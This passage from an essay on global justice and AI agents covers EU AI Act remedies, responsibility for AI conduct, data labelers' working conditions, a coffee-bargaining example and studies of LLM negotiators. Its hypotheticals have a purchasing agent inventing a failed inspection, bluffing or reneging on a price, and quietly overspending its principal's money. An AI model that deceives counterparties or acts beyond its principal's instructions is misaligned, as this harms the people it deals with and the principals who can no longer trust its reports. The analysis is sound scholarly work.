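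Wanjiru's remaining option is to complain under the AI Act. Since the developer made both the model and the agent, she would complain to the AI Office about the developer and to a German authority about the importer. She might have a case if the developer had designed the agent to sign its emails "Thomas" and never disclose that it was software, because people generally have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The invented inspection did more harm, but it probably doesn't break the Act. The Act bans deceptive techniques only if they distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and she had already spent her money when the agent lied. The postponed rules wouldn't help her either, because buying furniture is not a high-risk use.

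The Council of Europe's convention covers discrimination as a human rights issue, so it would be relevant if the agent had dropped her because it rated businesses owned by women as bad risks. But the convention is not in force, and the United States has not ratified it. The EU has ratified it, but will apply it to private companies through the AI Act. She would therefore have to turn to the same regulators, and a finding in her favor would still not pay for her timber.

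Wanjiru would be worse off if the importer were in Dubai and sold nothing in Europe. The AI Act would not normally apply to the importer's use of the agent, and she would have to find out what courts in Dubai could do for her.

### Comparing these rules with a sovereign

None of these arrangements gives Wanjiru and the importer the common sovereign Nagel requires. The EU comes closest, since it has a parliament, a court and inspectors, but it does not make rules in Wanjiru's name or ask her to uphold them. A German court would treat her as an equal party to a contract without asking whether the contract divided the gains fairly. If the importer planned to resell each stool for €150, any increase in her €40 would be left to negotiation. On Nagel's view, the importer may not cheat her, but these arrangements give her no claim to more.

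Cohen and Sabel require only a body that makes rules for people who have no real option of leaving. The UN panel and the Dialogue make no rules, and a legislature can ignore the model law. A state can leave the Council of Europe's convention after a few months' notice and, unlike a state that leaves the World Trade Organization, would not lose access to anyone's market.

Cohen and Sabel's test applies better to some foreigners affected by the AI Act than to others. A firm in Nairobi that sells hiring software to German employers will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027 or give up those customers. It had no vote on the rules, and leaving the European market may not be a realistic option. Cohen and Sabel were writing about global bodies, but their reasoning suggests that EU lawmakers should at least hear the firm's objections and give its costs some weight. Wanjiru's position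 is different because the Act regulates the companies she deals with and places no duties on her. She complains that it protects her too little, and the test covers that complaint less fully.

In cases like Wanjiru's, the most common gap is that no institution covers both parties. No tax system applies to both her and the importer, and no regulator that could discipline the companies is responsible for compensating her. Overlapping authority is a smaller problem, because EU rules usually determine which country's law a German court applies to a contract. Contract law is the main exception, since a capable court can hear both sides, but Wanjiru can't afford to sue. An agent that leaves the other side's protection to the courts therefore has a fairly good excuse when an order is worth €700,000, but a poor one when the loss is €7,000 and its principal knows Wanjiru is unlikely to sue.

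## Who bears the duty when the agent is an AI system

In the example of the canceled order, the purchasing agent told Wanjiru that her stools had failed an inspection that never took place. Most people would say the agent owed her the truth. That could mean that the software itself had a duty to her, that the importer or the developer had one, or that somebody should have built the software to meet a standard of honesty. The answer matters to Wanjiru in practice, because the software has no money to compensate her with.

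### Whether an AI system can have duties

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) writes that most philosophers think AI systems cannot bear responsibility because they lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality. This last term roughly means having attitudes about attitudes, such as wanting a supplier to believe something. Buddeberg also regards responsibility as a practice of answering to the people one's actions affect. An AI agent can give Wanjiru any number of reasons, including false ones like the invented inspection. But it loses nothing if she rejects its explanation, and she can't make it pay her.

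Companies have duties even though they aren't human, and the law could treat AI agents similarly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal for "legal actorship without legal personhood", under which the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a practical reason to take this idea seriously, using the example of a founder who hires AI agents instead of employees to research a market, develop a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. Nobody supervises the agents after the first instructions, but what they do will still either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

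An AI agent can break a rule, but a driverless train can also break a speed limit, and nobody concludes that the train had a duty to slow down. The comparison with companies is not very close either, because a company has money and directors whom a court can question. Someone could set up a fund to pay each AI agent's debts, but the duty to pay would then in practice fall on whoever had to fill the fund.

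The hardest case is an agent that has lost its principal, for instance because the firm that used it has dissolved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of AI agents that attaches every obligation to a legal person. An agent cut off from its principal would lose its authority when its credentials expired or when it went too long without checking in, and other systems would then refuse to deal with it. This would stop the agent from placing new orders, but it wouldn't provide payment for those it had already placed. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognize such an agent as a person.

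Young's social connection model asks people to organize and press for new rules, so it may not suit machines any better, even though it assigns responsibility without blame. Few importers would want a purchasing agent that lobbied governments on its own initiative, and most suppliers probably wouldn't either. Buddeberg goes further and argues that people should not want to build AI with agency and responsibility of its own.

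### Duties of the people behind the system

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) separates agency from responsibility. A system can be an agent in a narrow sense while people are responsible for what it does, as an employer may be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then causes harm. People can also be responsible without being at fault. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim give the example of someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop. He doesn't deserve blame, but he may still have to pay for the repair. Similarly, the importer could owe Wanjiru her money even if nobody who worked there did anything wrong.

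More than one party can be responsible for the same event. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Morgan, 2023) separates the questions of who is responsible, in what sense, and for what. The importer is legally responsible for the broken contract. The developer may have caused the lie by training an agent that makes up excuses to get out of orders. A manager may have neglected the task of reviewing cancellations.

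The main weakness of this approach is that some wrongs require a state of mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many areas of law depend on intent, which is hard to apply to AI systems. If a human buyer had invented the inspection, Wanjiru could accuse him of fraud. Here an AI system invented it, and neither the developer nor the importer meant to deceive her, so she may have nobody to accuse. Her contract claim survives because it doesn't depend on what anybody intended.

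Companies sometimes try to close such gaps by having a person approve the system's decisions. Buddeberg thinks this works only if that person can understand the proposed decision, knows the relevant moral and legal considerations, and has time to review it properly. A clerk who approves 400 cancellations in a morning can't review each one properly, and holding her responsible would mostly protect her employer.

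### Duty as a design standard

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats AI agents as fundamentally software and uses the law on human agents to specify goals to meet and harms to avoid. This avoids the question of what software can owe. On this approach, "the agent owes Wanjiru the truth" is like "the bridge must carry forty tons", a requirement that engineers can build to and inspectors can test even though the bridge owes drivers nothing.

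Supporters of law-following AI want developers to build agents that refuse unlawful instructions. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals whether or not the law allows it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that developers train such systems rather than writing their behavior out as rules. A programmer can make it impossible to submit an order form without an address, but nobody can rule out lying by an agent in the same way. A developer can measure how often the agent lies and keep working to reduce it.

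A standard borrowed from the law can also be too weak. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. Where the law is missing or nobody enforces it, a duty to obey the law requires very little of an agent, so the standard must come from elsewhere.

A standard also needs someone responsible for meeting it. If the bridge collapses, people want to know who failed to build or maintain it properly. So the most defensible view is that when an AI agent "owes" a supplier honesty, the people who build, sell and use the agent owe it to her to make the agent honest, and to put things right when it isn't. Inspectors can then test whether the agent is honest, and the supplier has someone to sue if it isn't. This view would need revision if AI systems ever met the conditions that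 Buddeberg describes.

### Young's ideas applied to AI

American hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, and its predictions were as accurate for Black patients as for white ones. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally sick, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 percent to more than 46 percent.

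Himmelreich and Lim consider this a structural injustice because it can be explained without a racist programmer or doctor. Spending is lower for several reasons, including the distance to hospitals, distrust of the medical system and doctors' assumptions about their patients. The algorithm made these factors part of the decision about who gets help.

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) trace the problem to the choice of what to build. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anemia. The two diseases are about equally severe, but cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anemia mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital health records, which are more common in rich countries, so they tend to work on those countries' diseases. Lin and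 Chen conclude that nearly everyone involved shares responsibility, from chief executives to people who use AI services. They use Young's four parameters and Zheng's roles to work out who should do what, and name the leaders of technology companies and governments as the people with power.

Buddeberg applies the idea of shared responsibility to the rules themselves. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are responsible for their own tasks and also, together, for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. For AI, this means that citizens should keep asking whether laws such as the EU's AI Act are just, rather than treat compliance as enough. Apel's idea resembles Goodin's view that bathers without a lifeguard have a duty to appoint one.

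Buddeberg recognizes that public discussion is a fragile basis for this, because the companies people would be discussing own many of the platforms they would use. Valentini would excuse people whose contribution was certain to be pointless. But Buddeberg thinks the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success, since collective action can at least keep an injustice from growing.

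*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) examines the burdens AI places on low- and middle-income countries. These countries supply minerals and cheap labor, and some of their workers are traumatized by the material they have to review, while much of the benefit may go elsewhere. The European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write the rules that other countries have to accept.

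Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015. But the estimate values poorer countries' labor and resources at rich countries' prices, a method many economists would dispute, and it covers the whole economy, not just AI.

Their standard comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists capabilities that people need for a life of dignity, such as bodily health and control over their environment. Her list helps identify what counts as deprivation, which Young left fairly vague, but it is less useful for deciding which company should address it. Nussbaum says multinational corporations have a responsibility to promote capabilities in the regions where they operate, but an AI company can buy work from a region without opening an office there.

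### Who owes what to a data labeler

AI developers need people to sort, describe and check the material their systems learn from. Before one system could write autopsy reports, for example, workers had to sort and annotate thousands of pieces of material, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Some labelers work for contractors, while others find tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. These platforms treat them as independent "work providers", according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

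Buddeberg finds labelers' conditions strikingly similar to those of Young's garment workers. She relies on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes very short contracts, long hours, constant surveillance and pay at or below subsistence level, especially in East Africa and Southeast Asia. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, March 2026) described Kenyan workers as still underpaid. Much of the other recent evidence from Kenya comes from lawsuits, which show what workers allege but not what a typical labeler earns.

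The two models of responsibility apply to the people and organizations in this supply chain as follows.

| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling contractor | Answers first for wages, safety and unlawful dismissals | Can tell clients what their prices and deadlines do to workers |
| AI developer | May answer for harm that it controlled, or could foresee and cheaply avoid | Has the most power and gains the most, so it has the most to do |
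| Government where labelers live | Rarely has to compensate workers for failing to enforce the law | Can set standards, preferably together with countries that compete for the same work |
| Customer | Almost never liable | Can ask about labeling before buying, especially if it is a hospital or government that buys a lot |
| Labeler | Not liable | Can organize and inform outsiders, if it is safe to do so |

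The contractor is the easiest party to sue, but the company may not last. Sama, a labeling firm with a large office in Nairobi, worked for Meta and OpenAI. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 people who reviewed content for Meta are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or roughly $28 million. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and firing people who didn't comply.

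In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract with Sama, which announced layoffs after trying to keep the work (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November, Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Losing the contract may have hurt Sama at least as much as the lawsuits did. Either way, workers who win a judgment against Sama may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

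That makes the client's liability more important. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites research by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, who found that annotation criteria and supervision are so strict that the labels tend to reflect the client's judgment more than the worker's. A client that controls the work this closely can't easily claim to know nothing about how people do it, even if it can say that it bought labels and employed nobody. Controlling the labels doesn't mean controlling wages, though, so a court might hold the client responsible for workers' exposure to traumatic material but not for their low pay.

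How much a developer should pay data labelers depends partly on what higher pay would cost it. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labeling violent and abusive text, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Doubling a $2 wage would have added 16 percent to OpenAI's bill if Sama had kept the same amount for itself. OpenAI could afford that, so it could hardly claim that the cost left it no choice. But raising pay on one contract would not change what labelers earn elsewhere. Under Young's model, a developer would also have to press for common terms, much as clothing brands did in the Bangladesh Accord, and avoid moving work away from labelers who organize.

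Outsourcing causes similar problems where labor law is stronger. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. More than half had begun legal action alleging pay discrimination by language and origin. A minority union is suing both companies over the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. The main unions had at least negotiated the terms of the layoffs.

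Governments have reasons to be lenient. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side. Governments that fear losing this work to their neighbors face the same pressure as those competing for clothing factories, and clients can move data labeling more easily because it needs less equipment.

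AI customers have a better excuse than the clothes shoppers Young discusses. Most people know that someone sewed their shirt, but Buddeberg says very few users know how much human labor goes into an AI system, and that companies deliberately hide it. She also thinks AI has become almost impossible to avoid, whereas most people in rich countries could easily buy fewer clothes. These are good reasons not to blame a student who uses a chatbot, but they don't excuse a health ministry that spends millions on AI without asking who labeled the data.

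Labelers know the most about what is wrong with their working conditions, and in Kenya some of them have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better treatment. Under Young's model, they share responsibility for changing those conditions. But a labeler whose client can replace her with someone in another country has little opportunity to act safely, and Gunnemyr and McKeown would accept that kind of excuse.

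### One design choice in millions of dealings

Unlike Young's shoppers, AI developers may be able to measure what they contribute to an injustice, because a single decision of theirs can affect millions of people in the same way.

Lin and Chen doubt that this makes liability easier to apply. Many people and technologies contribute to an AI system, so perhaps nobody has enough control over the result. Even the engineers may not understand why a system produced a particular output. But Obermeyer's team traced the bias in the hospital algorithm to one decision, to predict costs instead of health. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted both, the bias fell by 84 percent. They didn't have to understand every step inside the algorithm, because they could compare the results of the two versions.

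Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that checks work for labeling platforms. The agent rejects any label that two other workers disagree with, and the worker isn't paid for it. The platforms process ten million labels a month at ten cents each, and the agent rejects 4 percent of them. Three-quarters of the rejected labels are right, because they came from the few workers who knew a regional dialect. Together these workers lose $30,000 a month. A human supervisor who applied the same rule to 10,000 labels a month would cost workers $30 a month.

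The developer could discover this by running the agent on a thousand labels that experts had already checked. It could then have another qualified person look at each rejected label, which would cost the platforms $40,000, or 4 percent of what they spend on labels. Once the developer knows about the problem, the harm is foreseeable and fairly cheap to avoid, so the developer meets the test that Barry and Macdonald propose for liability. Ignorance might excuse the developer in the first month, but not after hundreds of workers have complained. If the developer offers the extra check and a platform turns it off to save money, the platform is mostly to blame.

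So for harms like this one, liability again applies to much of the case, because the developer has the power to correct them. Telling the dialect speakers that everyone in the industry shares responsibility for their lost pay would be too generous to the developer, which could restore that pay on its own by changing a setting.

Liability can't cover everything, however. Comparing the two versions shows how much pay the workers lose because of the setting, but not why they accept ten cents a label. That depends on unemployment, competition between platforms and how easily clients can move the work. A developer might also lose customers to a rival whose agent skips the extra check. In that case the developer has to work with others on a common rule, as Young would advise, which is easier for a handful of developers than for millions of shoppers.

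Branford and Kraft come close to this argument when they discuss benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. They call the harm avoidable in McKeown's sense because, although well-meaning researchers keep the system going, the harm is now foreseeable and influential companies can change the system. Himmelreich and Lim add that people with more power or a larger causal role have heavier responsibilities, and that some may also deserve blame. Neither work bases its argument on how often a single design choice repeats, but repetition makes both the power and the causal role easier to demonstrate.

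A case before Kenya's High Court raises the issue in a much more serious form. In November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son, together with another Ethiopian and the Katiba Institute, alleges that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content during the Tigray war. Other people wrote the posts and fired the shots, but if the allegation is true, Meta's design choices affected what a great many people saw, and the killers' guilt would not clear the company. The petitioners would still have to show how much difference the algorithms made, and Meta holds most of the evidence.

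Repeating a design choice across many dealings also weakens the usual excuse for leaving fairness to institutions, which is that individuals can't know enough to correct the overall result. A developer that keeps records of millions of dealings, and can change how its system handles future ones with one update, is in some ways more like a legislature than like the parents in Rawls's inheritance example.

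In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems now help determine whether background justice lasts, for instance when they decide who gets credit, insurance or public services. He concludes that principles of distributive justice apply to these systems, and that those who develop and use them have a duty to test them before use and explain in plain language how they perform. His argument concerns the major institutions of a society, so a statist could accept it and still deny that it covers a labeling platform whose workers live in another country.

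But a developer, unlike a legislature, doesn't answer to voters. Lin and Chen warn that relying on technology companies to solve these problems may give a few people power they haven't earned. A developer that quietly raised labelers' pay at the platforms' expense, because its staff thought ten cents was unfair, would be doing on a huge scale what the purchasing manager did when she secretly paid $7 for a $6 shirt. The developer has much less reason to hesitate over paying people for correct work, since the platforms had already promised to do that. For anything more ambitious, it should at least publish the rule so platforms and labelers can object.

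## A cross-border bargain conducted by an AI agent

An AI purchasing agent has to settle on a price, and the philosophers discussed so far would judge the same price differently. The following invented example uses round numbers to make the differences easy to see.

A small foreign roaster tells its AI agent to buy 10,000 kg of coffee for as little as possible, and no more than $5.00 a kg. The seller is a cooperative of forty families in a country whose government enforces neither contracts nor competition law. The cooperative's costs, including basic pay for the families' work, come to $3.00 a kg. It would need $3.60 a kg for the families to earn a living income, enough for decent food, housing, health care and schooling. The only other buyer nearby is a trader who offers $3.00, so the agent can get the coffee for $3.10.

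Any price between $3.00 and $5.00 benefits both sides, and the total gain is $2.00 a kg, or $20,000. At $3.10 the cooperative gets $1,000 of that, or 5 percent, and the roaster gets $19,000. At $3.60 the cooperative gets $6,000, or 30 percent. The higher price would cost the roaster $5,000 more and bring each family another $125.

### What each view requires

The verdicts below are inferences, since these philosophers were writing about people, firms and states.

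| | Price | Using the growers' lack of other buyers | What the roaster needs to hear | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | $3.10 is allowed | Allowed without threats or fraud | Whether the families are in severe need | No duty of justice to create them |
| Cohen and Sabel | $3.10 is allowed in a private sale | Allowed, but growers need a say in any standard they can't avoid | Growers' objections to standards it helps to write | Give growers' losses some weight |
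| Young | $3.10 is defensible only if the roaster is working for change | Allowed, but not to break up the cooperative | Why the growers accept so little | Join others to change the conditions |
| Goodin | About what a protected seller would get | The agent should hold back | That nobody protects the growers | Help to provide a protector |
| Valentini | $3.10 violates no right unless the roaster promised more | No violation of rights, but perhaps unkind | How badly off the families are, and whether other roasters would join a scheme | Do a fair share, and offer to do it |

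Nagel leaves dealings between people in different states to bargaining and humanitarian concern, so the agent may take the $3.10. If the families are going hungry, a roaster that has just gained $19,000 should probably help, but it could give the money to a local clinic and leave the price alone. If the families eat well enough but can't afford secondary school, Nagel's humanitarian duty probably doesn't apply, because a living income is well above the level of severe need.

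For Cohen and Sabel, a private sale creates no intermediate duties, because no organization is making rules for the growers. But suppose an association of foreign roasters writes the grading standard that every buyer uses, and the agent asks for 20 cents off because the beans are too small under that standard. As a member, the roaster should then make sure that growers can object to the standard and that the association considers their losses when revising it.

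Young would care less about this one price than about why the families have to accept it. A roaster this small can't change the coffee trade, but it can join other buyers in publishing what they pay, or help growers find more customers. Its agent shouldn't try to break up the cooperative by offering individual members $3.20 to sell outside it, because that would obstruct the growers' collective action. The liability model adds little here because the families are better off selling at $3.10 than selling to the trader, whereas a late order that forces a night shift harms the workers.

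Goodin would expect the most restraint in the bargaining itself. A working competition authority might have stopped buyers from dividing the region among themselves, and a working court would make them pay what they had promised. The families have neither protection, so the roaster shouldn't press its advantage hard. One natural benchmark is the price of similar coffee in countries where growers have both. If that price is $3.80, the agent should offer something close to it, which is more than a living income requires. If it is $3.30, the same reasoning supports only that much, and the families stay below a living income. Goodin's model doesn't settle whether outsiders owe them the difference.

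On Valentini's view, the cooperative has no right to $3.60, because the roaster hasn't promised it or taken on a role that requires it. The roaster's duty of justice is to do its fair share to create better rules. If that share were $1,500 a year toward an arbitration service for coffee contracts, the roaster should offer to pay it. If the other roasters refuse to join, the roaster, like the shopkeeper John, may have to give more to charity instead, but the families couldn't insist on receiving the money.

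### Where the views agree

None of these views would let the agent invent a rival offer of $2.95 or a failed quality test, or agree to $3.60 while planning to pay $3.10 on delivery. Even Nagel, who accepts the fewest duties across borders, leaves little room for fraud.

Whether the agent may bluff is less clear. Human negotiators often claim that they can't go any higher when they can, and a seller who expects this is hardly deceived. But if an agent with a limit of $5.00 says "I can't pay more than $3.20," a cooperative that rarely deals with foreign firms may believe it. The agent doesn't need to bluff, because it can decline to discuss its limit, and no view on the list requires it to reveal the $5.00.

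The views differ on whether the agent must share what it knows about prices. Suppose the agent knows, and the cooperative doesn't, that similar coffee sells for $3.80 across the border. Nagel would probably let the agent keep this to itself. Goodin's reasoning suggests that it should tell the cooperative, because a competent protector of growers would publish prices.

All these views also give the agent a reason to tell the roaster what the price means for the growers, although none of these philosophers discusses such reports. Any duties belong mainly to the roaster, which can't consider humanitarian aid, a higher price or a campaign for better rules if it sees only an invoice for $31,000.

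### Whether rivals would undercut a generous roaster

A roaster that pays $3.60 while its rivals pay $3.10 for similar coffee might lose its customers. Coffee loses roughly 15 percent of its weight in roasting, so the difference comes to about 15 cents on a 250-gram bag.

The objection fails in the example because the roaster's limit of $5.00 already reflects what it can charge its customers, and at $3.60 it still gains $14,000 from the deal. The objection becomes serious if rivals pass their savings on to customers. If they cut their prices so far that the coffee is worth only $3.50 a kg to this roaster, it will lose money at $3.60, though it could still pay $3.30. It could pay $3.60 year after year only if its rivals had to pay it too.

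Joint action is also less necessary here than it was for building safety in Bangladesh. Every extra cent per kilo reaches the families whatever other roasters do, whereas a half-built staircase protects nobody. Valentini's excuse for people whose contribution would be pointless may therefore justify staying out of a hopeless campaign for new rules, but it doesn't justify paying a low price.

### Whether the agent may give away the roaster's money

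The extra $5,000 belongs to the roaster, which asked its agent to pay as little as possible. The $5.00 limit isn't permission to be generous below that price. An agent that could buy at $3.10 but quietly paid $3.60 would be doing what the purchasing manager did when she secretly overpaid for shirts.

This objection rules out paying extra without the roaster's knowledge, but the agent can ask the roaster. It could report that the cooperative will accept $3.10, that its members would then earn less than a living income, and that paying $3.60 would bring them up to one for another $5,000. The roaster can reply in a minute or set a policy for all its future purchases. It may also have reasons to pay more. For example, if it promises on its packaging that growers earn a living income, paying $3.10 would make that promise false.

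If the roaster says no, the agent could refuse to make the purchase, but the families would then be left with the trader's $3.00 and lose $1,000. Refusing makes more sense when the roaster wants the agent to lie, because the agent can refuse the lie and still make the purchase.

Developers have begun to give their models instructions about such cases. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation, but "without representing their interests". It should treat a business that uses it roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, following reasonable instructions without asking why but giving less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. It should treat instructions from the other side only as information, so a message from the cooperative telling it to ignore its budget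 would have no authority.

Under these rules, Claude could buy the coffee at $3.10 but couldn't invent a failed quality test. "Considerate" might mean only that Claude should be polite, or that it should mention the living income to the roaster. Under the constitution, Claude should also use good judgment about the wellbeing of people it doesn't work for, which supports the second reading. But the passage on negotiation doesn't distinguish a seller who has a lawyer and a working court from one who has neither, and for Goodin that difference determines how hard the agent may bargain.

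### When one side has the better agent

The cooperative might use an AI agent too, probably a cheaper one than the roaster's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how deals change when one side has a weaker agent. Nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and houses for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the test, sellers with a weaker model received 9.5 percent less on average, and buyers with a weaker model paid roughly 2 percent more.

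A loss of 9.5 percent could ruin a seller with a thin margin. If the cooperative would have sold at $3.30 with an equally good agent, a price 9.5 percent lower would be just under $2.99, which doesn't cover its costs. A competent agent would refuse such an offer, but some weaker agents accepted prices below cost. The smallest model in the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, did so at a rate of about 8 percent.

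These models are now old. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. With the least capable group of models, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost one side money. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the best. A cooperative could therefore avoid the worst mistakes by using a better model, or by having a simple program reject any price below $3.00.

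However, better models didn't always get a larger share of the gain. Among one company's models, the more capable one did better, but Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller despite being highly capable. It kept 27 percent of the gain against other companies' models, while Google's best model kept 48 percent. On the coffee deal, that difference would be worth $4,200. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its results.

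In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets without further human input. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other markets, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

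Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

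This was a pilot among colleagues who had volunteered and didn't depend on the money, but it suggests that a cooperative with a weak agent might never realize it was losing out. That matters for Goodin's condition that everyone should have a competent advocate. A lawyer can usually see that the tenant across the courtroom has no lawyer, but when a cooperative has a poor agent, both sides may fail to notice how bad it is.

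The roaster could also affect the result without choosing a better model. Liang and Xu told the agents how patient each side was, meaning how much it would lose by waiting for a deal. These settings explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how agents divided the gain. A principal can choose what its agent assumes about patience, so a roaster that sets this to get the lowest price can hardly say that the software chose $3.10. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after the researchers accounted for asking prices.

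### Whether agents exploit a weak position

An agent can have an advantage because it bargains well, or because the other side has nowhere else to go. The coffee agent's advantage is mostly of the second kind, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how well AI agents use it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the quality of each side's alternatives and the time pressure on each side. The models mostly failed to adjust to these differences, and conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found that, with every model tested, buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly seller.

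Results on private information also conflict. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier's agent that knew the purchaser's maximum price used that figure to anchor the price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the agent that knew more about its partner tended to get less in return for its concessions. An agent that finds out the cooperative's costs might open at $3.01, or it might waste the advantage. A roaster that doesn't want its agent to exploit this information would do better to tell it so than to rely on it to bargain badly, especially as models improve.

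The bargaining rules may matter more than the model. Liang and Xu's agents took turns making offers, and even their weakest seller kept 27 percent of the gain when it faced another company's model. The cooperative gets 5 percent because the agent can make an offer and wait until the growers have to accept it. If the cooperative had three foreign buyers, it would probably get a better price even with a mediocre agent.

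*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies for unequal agents: offering everyone a basic level of service, and certifying agents' abilities so that people can have their agents deal only with others of similar strength. The first would help the cooperative. The second would help only if the cooperative could afford to turn away a buyer with a stronger agent, but it would then have to go back to the trader.

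### Whether agents keep bargains that nobody enforces

The absence of contract law can hurt the cooperative even if the agent promises a good price. Suppose the roaster wants the coffee dried in an unusual way that costs the cooperative another $0.20 a kg and adds no value for other buyers. The agent promises $3.60 a kg, but once the coffee is dry, it offers $3.10. The cooperative has already spent $3.20 a kg, but it accepts because the trader would pay only $3.00, and it loses $1,000. A cooperative that expects this will refuse to dry the coffee that way, and both sides will lose a deal that would have benefited them.

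Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 1,440 games between agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. In some games, the buyer had an option to buy the product for $15,000. The table compares the agents with people who played a similar game in an experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

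| What the parties agreed | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, but the buyer could let it lapse and make a lower offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no sale if the buyer didn't use it | 90.9% | 100% |

Many people invested even when the buyer was free to go back on the suggested price, perhaps because they felt that an agreed price created some entitlement. The agents invested only when the buyer could not make a new offer. Their caution made sense, because buyers' agents never offered more than $1,000 when asked what they would pay for an adapted product. In a follow-up experiment without the instruction to maximize profit, the sellers' investment decisions stayed the same.

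Where no court enforces contracts, a buyer can renegotiate any of them. The cooperative therefore faces the condition under which none of the AI sellers in the games invested. The games strongly support Nagel's Hobbesian claim that people need assurance before they act on an agreement, at least when strangers deal with each other only once. But the agents in the games had no reputation or future business to lose.

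*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points, and scored the results from 0, for universal selfishness, to 100, for full cooperation.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past behavior and that of its earlier partners | 23 |
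| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past behavior only | 32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70 |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80 |

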